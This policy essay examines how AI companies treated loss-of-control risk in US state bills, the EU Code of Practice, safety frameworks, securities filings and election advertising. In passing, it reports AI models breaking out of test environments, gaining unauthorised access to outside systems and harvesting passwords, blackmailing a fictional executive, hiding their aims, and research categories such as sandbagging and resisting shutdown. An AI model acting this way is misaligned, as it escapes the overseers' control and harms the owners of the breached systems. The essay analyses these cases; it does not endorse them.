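| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted |
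| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers | Checks kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept |
| Remove the catch-all clause on other grave harms | Clause kept |

Anthropic did not ask legislators to remove or weaken the clause on models acting with limited oversight. But its preference for deterrence mattered more for that clause than for most, because lawsuits after the fact can work when the harm ends and someone is left to pay damages, and loss of control might meet neither condition. Anthropic's exception for imminent danger would help only if officials heard about the danger in time.

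In Anthropic's second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on August 21, Dario Amodei wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, so it did not think California should wait. The specific risks in the letter are all misuse, through cyberattacks and biology, possibly "in as little as 1-3 years". The letter omits the line about autonomous systems that was in the first letter four weeks earlier. Perhaps Amodei thought a governor weighing a veto would respond better to the nearer danger. The second letter still uses the phrase "catastrophic risk" throughout, which covers both misuse and loss of control.

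Other opponents barely changed their position. On August 23 CalChamber and its allies conceded that amendments had dealt with perjury and some questions of timing but said they left "untenable liability risks". Two weeks later, urging a veto, CalChamber complained that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability" and required customer checks and kill switches. The liability complaint is hard to reconcile with the amended bill, which had replaced a promise of "reasonable assurance" with a duty of reasonable care, a familiar test of fault.

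### Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) praised other bills that dealt with "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, threats to privacy and infrastructure, and disruption at work. He objected that SB 1047 regulated models based only on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for important decisions. This argument is close to the industry's case for regulating uses.

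But he rejected other parts of the industry's case. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in the national security side of AI, and he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, which points towards regulating more developers. He did not base any of his objections on the idea that loss of control was too fanciful a danger for law. The same day, he announced that a group of experts would advise him on what to do next.

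The letters only partly explain the governor's decision. California requires organisations that hire lobbyists to report which bills they worked on and how much they spent, but not what they said in the governor's office. In its letter, OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, though the company had only just taken a public position. During those months it could have asked for changes to any clause, including the one on limited oversight, without leaving a public record.

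A company's letter does not necessarily reflect what its engineers think, either. A researcher at one leading company told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047 and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". LAist found that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters to lawmakers but said little in them about the bill's protection for whistleblowers. That protection would have mattered for loss of control, because the evidence for that risk is usually held inside the developer. The companies may not have minded the protection, or may have thought it unwise to oppose it publicly.

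### SB 53, with clearer words and lighter duties

Newsom's experts reported in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their advice. His office presented it as a way to turn the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore lists loss of control explicitly, whereas SB 1047 had addressed it only indirectly, through the idea of a crime.

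The duties, by contrast, are limited. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must assess the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. They don't have to be able to shut a model down, and the law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic asked for in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

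Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It said it preferred federal rules but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", and it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. TechNet and other associations opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, at least as of the summer, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

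OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in August asking California to avoid duplicating the EU's new code and federal testing. It proposed that companies count as complying with state law if they signed the code or agreed to be tested by the federal government. In a public post, *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, it suggested that separate state rules would have made the Space Race hard to win. The EU code explicitly covers loss of control, but the federal tests that OpenAI described concerned "national security-related capabilities". A company that chose federal testing might therefore have escaped California's loss-of-control rules without arguing against them.

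In SB 53, California gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by letting state officials accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict, but it kept the clauses on loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, note that the law makes loss of control a "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Their report, which aims to define loss of control, lists SB 53 among the first laws to address it.

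The reporting rule covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and according to public accounts they got out through a software flaw, not by deceiving OpenAI. The law was in force by then, but it probably did not cover this incident, the nearest real case of loss of control. SB 1047's broader wording would have been more likely to cover it.

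### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Democrats Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. That version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by a model that, with "no meaningful human intervention", did something that would be a crime if a human did it. Developers could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Fines were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

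Trade associations urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark said Anthropic had not taken an official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and that large fines for technical breaches would endanger smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, its Senate sponsor, answered that it did not apply to small companies. Again, the public argument was about who would bear the duties and how much they would cost.

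Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The agreement cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban on risky releases. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law. Some of the industry's investors remained hostile to Bores, and a super PAC later spent heavily against him.

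### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

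Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. Stix and colleagues point out that this description does not require the loss to be irreversible, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* requires that nobody have a clear way to regain control. The code therefore covers more incidents, including ones that people eventually contain.

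Companies had many chances to get loss of control removed from the list, as drafting took about ten months and industry took part alongside hundreds of other participants. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, which was no longer on the compulsory list in the final version, but loss of control remained. The companies' loudest complaints during the drafting were about copyright, outside testing and requirements that they thought went beyond the Act.

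Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Google signed but warned that the code might slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from EU copyright law. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules. It had accepted the chapter that contains loss of control and refused the ones on transparency and copyright. If companies had feared the loss-of-control wording most, they would have done the reverse. Signing was cheap in one respect, though, since a company chooses for itself, within limits, what level of risk it finds acceptable.

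### The campaign to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models and systems. It made exceptions for criminal penalties and for general laws that treat AI like anything else. A state could still have prosecuted a fraudster who used AI, but could not have required a developer to test whether a model could help with fraud or weapons, or escape human control. The moratorium did not mention loss of control, but it would have blocked the kind of state law that addressed it.

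Large technology companies and investors lobbied for the moratorium, but Amodei opposed it. In a New York Times article that June, he called a ten-year moratorium too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The article, one of the most prominent pieces of industry advocacy that year, opened with a laboratory case of misalignment in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive.

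The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Senators, governors and state attorneys general of both parties talked mostly about children's safety, consumer protection, artists' rights and states' power to govern themselves, and loss of control had little to do with the vote. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

Congress also had a proposal for the kind of federal law that companies said they preferred. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Altman at a 2023 hearing, introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing. The tests would have covered loss of control, a danger Hawley had not listed at the hearing. The bill's definition of loss of control was too loose. As quoted by Stix and colleagues, it included any system that "operates beyond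 the scope intended" by its designers, which would describe many ordinary bugs. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions encourage false alarms and make the real danger look speculative.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. A leaked draft had criticized California's SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophic risk, but the signed order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's rules took effect as planned on January 1, 2026.

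In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework. States would keep general powers such as protecting children and preventing fraud, but they could not regulate the development of AI or penalise developers when a third party used their models to break the law. The second restriction concerns misuse and is nearly what Google had requested a year earlier. The restriction on regulating development would affect the clauses on loss of control in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require developers to look for such failures in their own models.

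## What the same companies told engineers and investors

AI companies also write about danger for engineers and investors. In safety frameworks, they set out which abilities their engineers should test models for. In securities filings, they have to tell investors what could cost them money. If a company names loss of control in those documents but not in its lobbying, it left the danger out for some reason other than ignorance.

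### The dangers in twelve safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published theirs by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The counts below come from its list of the dangers each framework covers.

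| Danger | Frameworks covering it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or other CBRN weapons | 11 of 12 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 | All except Naver |
| Automated AI research or advanced autonomy | 6 of 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control or misalignment, by name | 3 of 12 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |

The count for cyberattacks includes Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, because its framework covers malware. All twelve frameworks cover some kind of misuse, but those from Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 do not list automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control as dangers.

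Automated AI research is hard to classify as either misuse or loss of control. If AI systems improve other AI systems faster than people can check the results, people may lose control, and the EU's Code of Practice names this as a possible source of loss of control. But Google describes the danger as the misuse of models that speed up AI progress, and Amazon worries that faster research will produce models that are better at helping with weapons and hacking. Counting all six companies as covering loss of control would therefore overstate how many do.

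Naver, a South Korean internet company, has the simplest scheme, which gives equal standing to two categories, loss of control and misuse. But METR does not include Naver among the nine companies that set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a company must add protections.

xAI did set a number, but it is a lax one. Its framework has a benchmark called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI will release a model if it is dishonest less than half the time. On questions about biology and chemistry that the model should refuse, xAI's limit is one answer in 20. A model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would resist being shut down.

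Google DeepMind's version is more relevant to loss of control. At its first level, a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out its seriously undermining human control. At the second, the company could not rule this out even by monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google calls the approach exploratory and both levels illustrative.

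Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, set a threshold for a model that could, if someone prompted it to, pay for its own computers through cybercrime and make unlimited copies of itself. The threshold therefore covers misuse that could turn into loss of control.

Some companies that made the Seoul promise had not written a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, lists six such companies, including the French developer Mistral. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not published a framework for severe risks. This is consistent with its request to Congress for rules about particular uses of AI.

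### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Companies that named a danger did not necessarily have a plan for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

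The team found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research questions instead. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, because they kept to fixed categories such as CBRN and hacking.

Companies have more protections against misuse than against loss of control. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers and watch for suspicious accounts. All twelve frameworks include such measures, and eleven include security to prevent theft of the model. Most of these protections keep outsiders from doing harm with a model and do much less about a model that causes harm inside the company, although good security would also make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers.

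The scores call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. They took their criteria from an earlier paper led by one of the team. They also say low scores may be natural in such a young field, which seems fair, since aviation regulators have had decades of accidents to learn from.

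The vague wording that critics identified is harder to excuse. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several judged their risk partly by what competitors were doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its rules.

### OpenAI's changing list

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself and escape. In April 2025 the company replaced this list, and in 2026 it published a separate document with categories that match European rules.

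| December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, in a separate document |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Kept | Cyber offence |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical kept; nuclear and radiological moved to a research list | CBRN |
| Persuasion | Dropped | Harmful manipulation |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement kept; long-range autonomy and self-copying moved to the research list | Loss of control |
| Not listed | Sandbagging (underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards added to the research list | No category of their own |

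OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for its three Tracked Categories. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. A category moved to the research list has no such thresholds, so a model could become good at copying itself without automatically triggering these rules.

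In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI described the revision as a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most." Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new attention to self-copying and evasion of safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. Both sides had a point, since OpenAI now described loss of control in more detail but had removed some of the consequences.

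In the research list, undermining safeguards includes deceiving people, colluding with the AI systems meant to monitor the model, and planting weaknesses in the safeguards' code. Self-copying includes resisting shutdown and gathering resources, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". OpenAI's submission to the White House about a month earlier included none of this.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gave loss of control its own set of risk levels. The framework's four categories matched those in the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI said the document dealt with "specific regulatory obligations". It also brought back persuasion, which the company had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI most likely made both changes because regulators asked for them.

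The Hugging Face break-in then led OpenAI to tighten its test environments and, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, the company cited both the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

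The Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Most people would call hacking a misuse risk, but here the category supported tighter control of a model within the company that developed it. This is some evidence that tests for misuse will also help with loss of control, though it is limited because OpenAI had already seen its models escape.

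In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of misalignment under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, starting with six cases from the previous six months. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* covered protection against both misuse and misalignment.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical work on behalf of its six members. It compared companies' frameworks in 2024. Stelling and colleagues quote the Forum describing "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". The description fits loss of control well, but the Forum's own programmes covered model security, hacking and biology.

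In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information on weaknesses in frontier models, threats to the models or from their misuse, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Loss of control is not on the list, although a model's ability to copy itself might come under the third subject. Banks warn each other about fraudsters in a similar way. This kind of sharing works best when the threat comes from an outsider, because every member gains from the warning and none is embarrassed by it, whereas a company whose own model misbehaves has to report on itself.

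Biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking are the only dangers that all six members' frameworks cover. Five also cover automated AI research or autonomy, but Meta does not treat these as dangers in themselves, and only Google lists misalignment. This suggests that the Forum's focus was narrower because its common position was roughly the list every member could accept.

### What listed companies tell shareholders

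American public companies must describe the main risks to their business in an annual report. Shareholders can sue a company that omits a known risk if the risk comes true, so lawyers have good reason to include too much.

Even so, few large companies mention loss of control. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. It checked 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for 24 AI risks. A language model did the first sorting, and people reviewed every result. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%.

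| Risk | Share of the top 100 acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |

The last three rows come closest to loss of control. Loss of human agency includes handing key decisions to AI, and dangerous capabilities include deception and self-copying, though criminals could exploit those too. Misuse appears far more often, but discrimination, which is usually neither misuse nor loss of control, comes first.

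Thirteen of the top 100, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Alibaba, build general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment. These companies are in the best position to know about misalignment, so their silence on it means more than a food company's would.

Companies can mention misuse without admitting that their own products are dangerous. For example, a bank that tells shareholders that criminals may attack it with AI would count as acknowledging cyberattacks. Misalignment is a fault in the product itself, so the company that makes it may find it more awkward to mention. The gap between 35% and 2% partly reflects how many companies expect to be victims.

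The study also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because none had publicly traded shares. The team gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the summer's break-ins, so the figures fairly reflect what companies had disclosed by the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's filing of October 2026

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a description of its business and risks called an S-1. Anthropic's became public on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The rocket and AI company SpaceX had used 38 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 for Meta's.

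Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. The company covered misuse such as malware, phishing and biological threats, but it also discussed loss of control at much greater length than in its 2025 submission to the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company on systems that might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

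The most specific passages concern Anthropic's own use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could sabotage that work, weaken the training of later models or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so it might become less able to measure how well they are aligned. It also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

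According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

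In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, thought the filing played down the danger because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He also read the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve itself, which Anthropic said it needed to do to keep up with its rivals. Anthropic's safety framework, by contrast, treats AI's ability to improve itself as a reason for stronger protection.

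The filing is unusually frank by Wall Street standards, but Mowshowitz's complaint is still reasonable. Securities law requires companies to disclose how a danger could hurt shareholders, which isn't always how it could hurt everyone else. Anthropic told investors that an accident at another AI company could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". The S-1 lists those responses as a risk to the company, though a campaigner would see them as the remedy.

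### Commitments, disclosures and lobbying as evidence

A lobbying letter shows what a company wants from government. The company loses nothing by leaving a danger out, so an omission is weak evidence of what its executives believe.

A safety framework is better evidence, because engineers have to test for the dangers it names, and outsiders can complain if they don't. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own framework has also risked a fine in California. A company that lists loss of control therefore probably takes it at least somewhat seriously, although vague wording makes the commitment easier to meet. Leaving it out is weaker evidence that the company dismisses the risk, since it may not know how to measure it.

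Companies have an incentive to list many dangers as risk factors, because including one has little downside and leaving one out may lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's long list therefore does not show which dangers its executives think likely. Anthropic also sells itself as the careful AI company, which gives it a commercial reason to talk about danger. The facts in the filing deserve more trust than the warnings, because a company that misstates facts to investors can face heavy penalties.

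The table below compares five companies' submissions to the White House with the safety frameworks that METR reviewed in December 2025. Microsoft's and Meta's submissions may also have mentioned other dangers.

| Company | Told the White House, March 2025 | Covered in its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chinese victory; weapons and hacking in passing | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement; self-copying and sabotage of safeguards under study |
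| Google | Misuse, briefly | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Anthropic | Biological weapons, hacking, theft of models; one line on control | CBRN, automated AI research; hacking under study |
| Microsoft | Threats from hostile states | CBRN, hacking, advanced autonomy |
| Meta | Chinese control of AI standards | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking |

Four of the five companies gave autonomy, automated research or control more room in their frameworks than in their submissions. OpenAI's case is the clearest because its two documents were only about a month apart and little else had changed. Part of the reason for the difference is that a framework lists things to test, while the White House had asked how to keep America ahead. That explains why the submissions covered more subjects, but not why OpenAI's included weapons and hacking and left out escaping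 models.

Anthropic's 2025 submission and its 2026 filing are a weaker comparison because its models broke into real companies between the two. The change in emphasis may be due as much to those break-ins as to the different audience.

Meta's lobbying, by contrast, matched what it told its engineers. Its framework also left out loss of control, mentioning automated AI research only as something that might make its models better at other dangerous tasks. That fits Yann LeCun's public disagreement with the extinction statement.

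## Advertising and election spending

AI companies, trade groups and investors also paid to reach voters directly. They began with advertisements about AI in general, and from August 2025 some funded campaigns for and against political candidates. Almost none of this advertising warned about misuse or loss of control, and when it mentioned any danger, it was usually that China would win the AI race.

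### Selling the benefits, then the race with China

TechNet launched a $25 million campaign called AI for America in December 2023. Its first advertisement, "What If", showed AI solving big problems and called for responsible development, according to TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, complained that too much of the conversation about AI was "focused on hypotheticals of what could go wrong".

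Early in 2024 TechNet ran a second advertisement, "This is AI", in Washington and in four states that were considering AI bills. It showed doctors using AI to find cancer, scientists using it to predict storms and police using it to prevent fraud, which is itself a common kind of AI misuse. Moore acknowledged "genuine risks" without listing them. TechNet's policy framework from the previous autumn dealt with privacy and bias, which are mostly neither misuse nor loss of control.

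The American Edge Project, a nonprofit that received $38 million from Meta in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, ran harsher advertisements. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 of them between February and June 2024. American Edge spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on these advertisements, and at least 6 million people saw them. The group argued that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States, and in one advertisement it called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". It did not name the bills it opposed in any of them.

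On May 8, 2025, the day Altman warned the Senate about authoritarian AI, Axios (2025) reported that American Edge had committed a seven-figure sum to a television advertisement called "Values". It told viewers that "China's vision is driven by censorship, oppression, and control". The advertisement was about which country would dominate AI, although a government that uses AI to censor its people is arguably misusing it. The only remedy it offered was to "protect our competitive edge".

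### Build American AI

Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz as its backers, and said it would support friendly candidates in both parties. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, described its goal as quashing a debate about "the risk of artificial intelligence overpowering humanity". If the Post's description is accurate, the founders had loss of control in mind but paid for advertising about other things.

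In Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the heads of Leading the Future promised to challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups". The group's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. In November 2025 it began a $10 million campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo. Building America's Future, a separate group that also wanted a uniform national approach, told viewers that "liberal states" were to blame for America losing the race to China, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

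Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up to "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Some of the ads called for a national standard without saying what it would contain, so a person who wanted strict federal rules could easily have signed up.

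The group also paid for less visible messages. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, quoted a WIRED report that marketing agencies had offered influencers sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological rise as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* listed the suggested subjects as jobs, data privacy and national security. Privacy was the closest this campaign came to the subject of misuse, and it again blamed China.

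In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", people who think AI may wipe out humanity, which is the clearest reference to loss of control in any of these campaigns. Others defended selling chips to China, though other messages the industry paid for took a different view of China. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement, naming Build American AI, so it is uncertain who paid for the rest.

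### Candidate advertisements that leave out AI

Leading the Future sends most of its election money through two other super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Its main rival is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has the same structure, with Jobs and Democracy backing Democrats and Defending Our Values backing Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of that network.

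In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks for the investigative group Bellingcat and found that they often did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) also reported that most of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. ArcaMax described the wording as generic.

| Advertisement | Paid for by | Subject | Danger named |
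|---|---|---|---|
| "What If", 2023 | TechNet | Benefits of AI | None specified |
| "This is AI", 2024 | TechNet | Cancer, storms, fraud | Fraud, which AI prevents |
| Facebook campaign, 2024 | American Edge | Small businesses, China | China overtaking America |
| "Values", 2025 | American Edge | Race with China | Chinese dominance of AI |
| Sign-up campaign, 2025–26 | Build American AI | Jobs, China | Losing to China |
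| For Chris Gober, Texas Republican | American Mission | Trump, technology investment | China, without mentioning AI |
| For Jessica Steinmann, Texas Republican | American Mission | Police, living costs, innovation | None |
| For Ben McAdams, Utah Democrat | Think Big | Fighting Trump's movement | None |
| Second attack on Alex Bores, New York Democrat | Think Big | Technology for immigration enforcement | None from AI |
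| For Val Hoyle, Oregon Democrat | One of the two networks | Drug companies, local jobs | None |
| For Carlos De La Cruz and Colin Allred, Texas | Public First's super PACs | Trump, for or against | None |

No row contains a warning about AI-made weapons or hacking, or about systems that escape control. But the sample is small, and journalists tend to pick the oddest examples. Several rows are also based on quotations and descriptions, so they could be missing a passing mention of a danger.

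The campaign against Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, soon moved from AI regulation to immigration. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) describes a first advertisement that attacked his bill. Six weeks later, a second accused him of making money from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, while he worked at the data company Palantir. Bores has said that he never worked on the ICE contract, and his campaign called the claims false and defamatory, according to City & State (2026). In a left-leaning Manhattan district, immigration was probably a better line of attack than a safety law that many voters might have liked.

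Political campaigns generally test messages before they pay to broadcast them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) makes this point about Democratic candidates, and the AI networks, which had far more money, very likely tested at least as much. Their testing is difficult to check, though. The Campaign Legal Center, an election-law nonprofit, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported the allegation that this hid who was making the advertisements.

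An advertisement shows what strategists expected to work on a particular audience, and is poor evidence of what the funders believe. Leading the Future funded ads that praised Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior" and McAdams in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and its funders can't have meant both. Leaving AI out of an ad also doesn't show that a group wants to hide AI's dangers, because Public First, which exists to get those dangers regulated, often left it out too.

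The absence of warnings about misuse is more informative, because the industry would presumably have put them in its most expensive communications if it had settled on misuse as its general message. Companies mentioned bioweapons and hackers mostly to officials, and talked to the public about jobs and China.

### Gifts, election spending and lobbying

Published totals for AI money in politics measure different things.

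| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms | Over $180 million | Donors on both sides, including money not yet spent |
| Election spending by AI-focused super PACs, to November 6, 2026 | $72.3 million | Federal candidates only |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024 | About $37 million | Registered lobbying by three companies |

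The first figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published in September 2026. The figure includes gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Altman, but also Anthropic. Some of these gifts later became election spending, so adding the first two rows would count that money twice.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide published by the Higher Ground Institute, gives the second figure. Only $27.9 million of it came from the pro-industry side, against $44.4 million from groups that wanted tighter rules or campaigned against the industry's influence. Leading the Future alone had raised $125 million by Koltai's count, so it had plenty left for issue advertising, staff or later elections. The writer Molly White's tracker gives a different total, $79 million across 68 seats. The $250 million in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes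 spending by the cryptocurrency industry.

The federal total also leaves out Meta's committees, which work mainly in state politics. AlterNet's *Explosive warning issued about who's really pulling Trump's strings* repeats a list from The Nation that includes the American Technology Excellence Project, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. The article accuses the AI lobby as a whole of filling the airwaves with advertisements that don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune found that one Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries, including legislative races. Meta owns data centres in Texas, and the legislature was preparing to debate how to regulate them.

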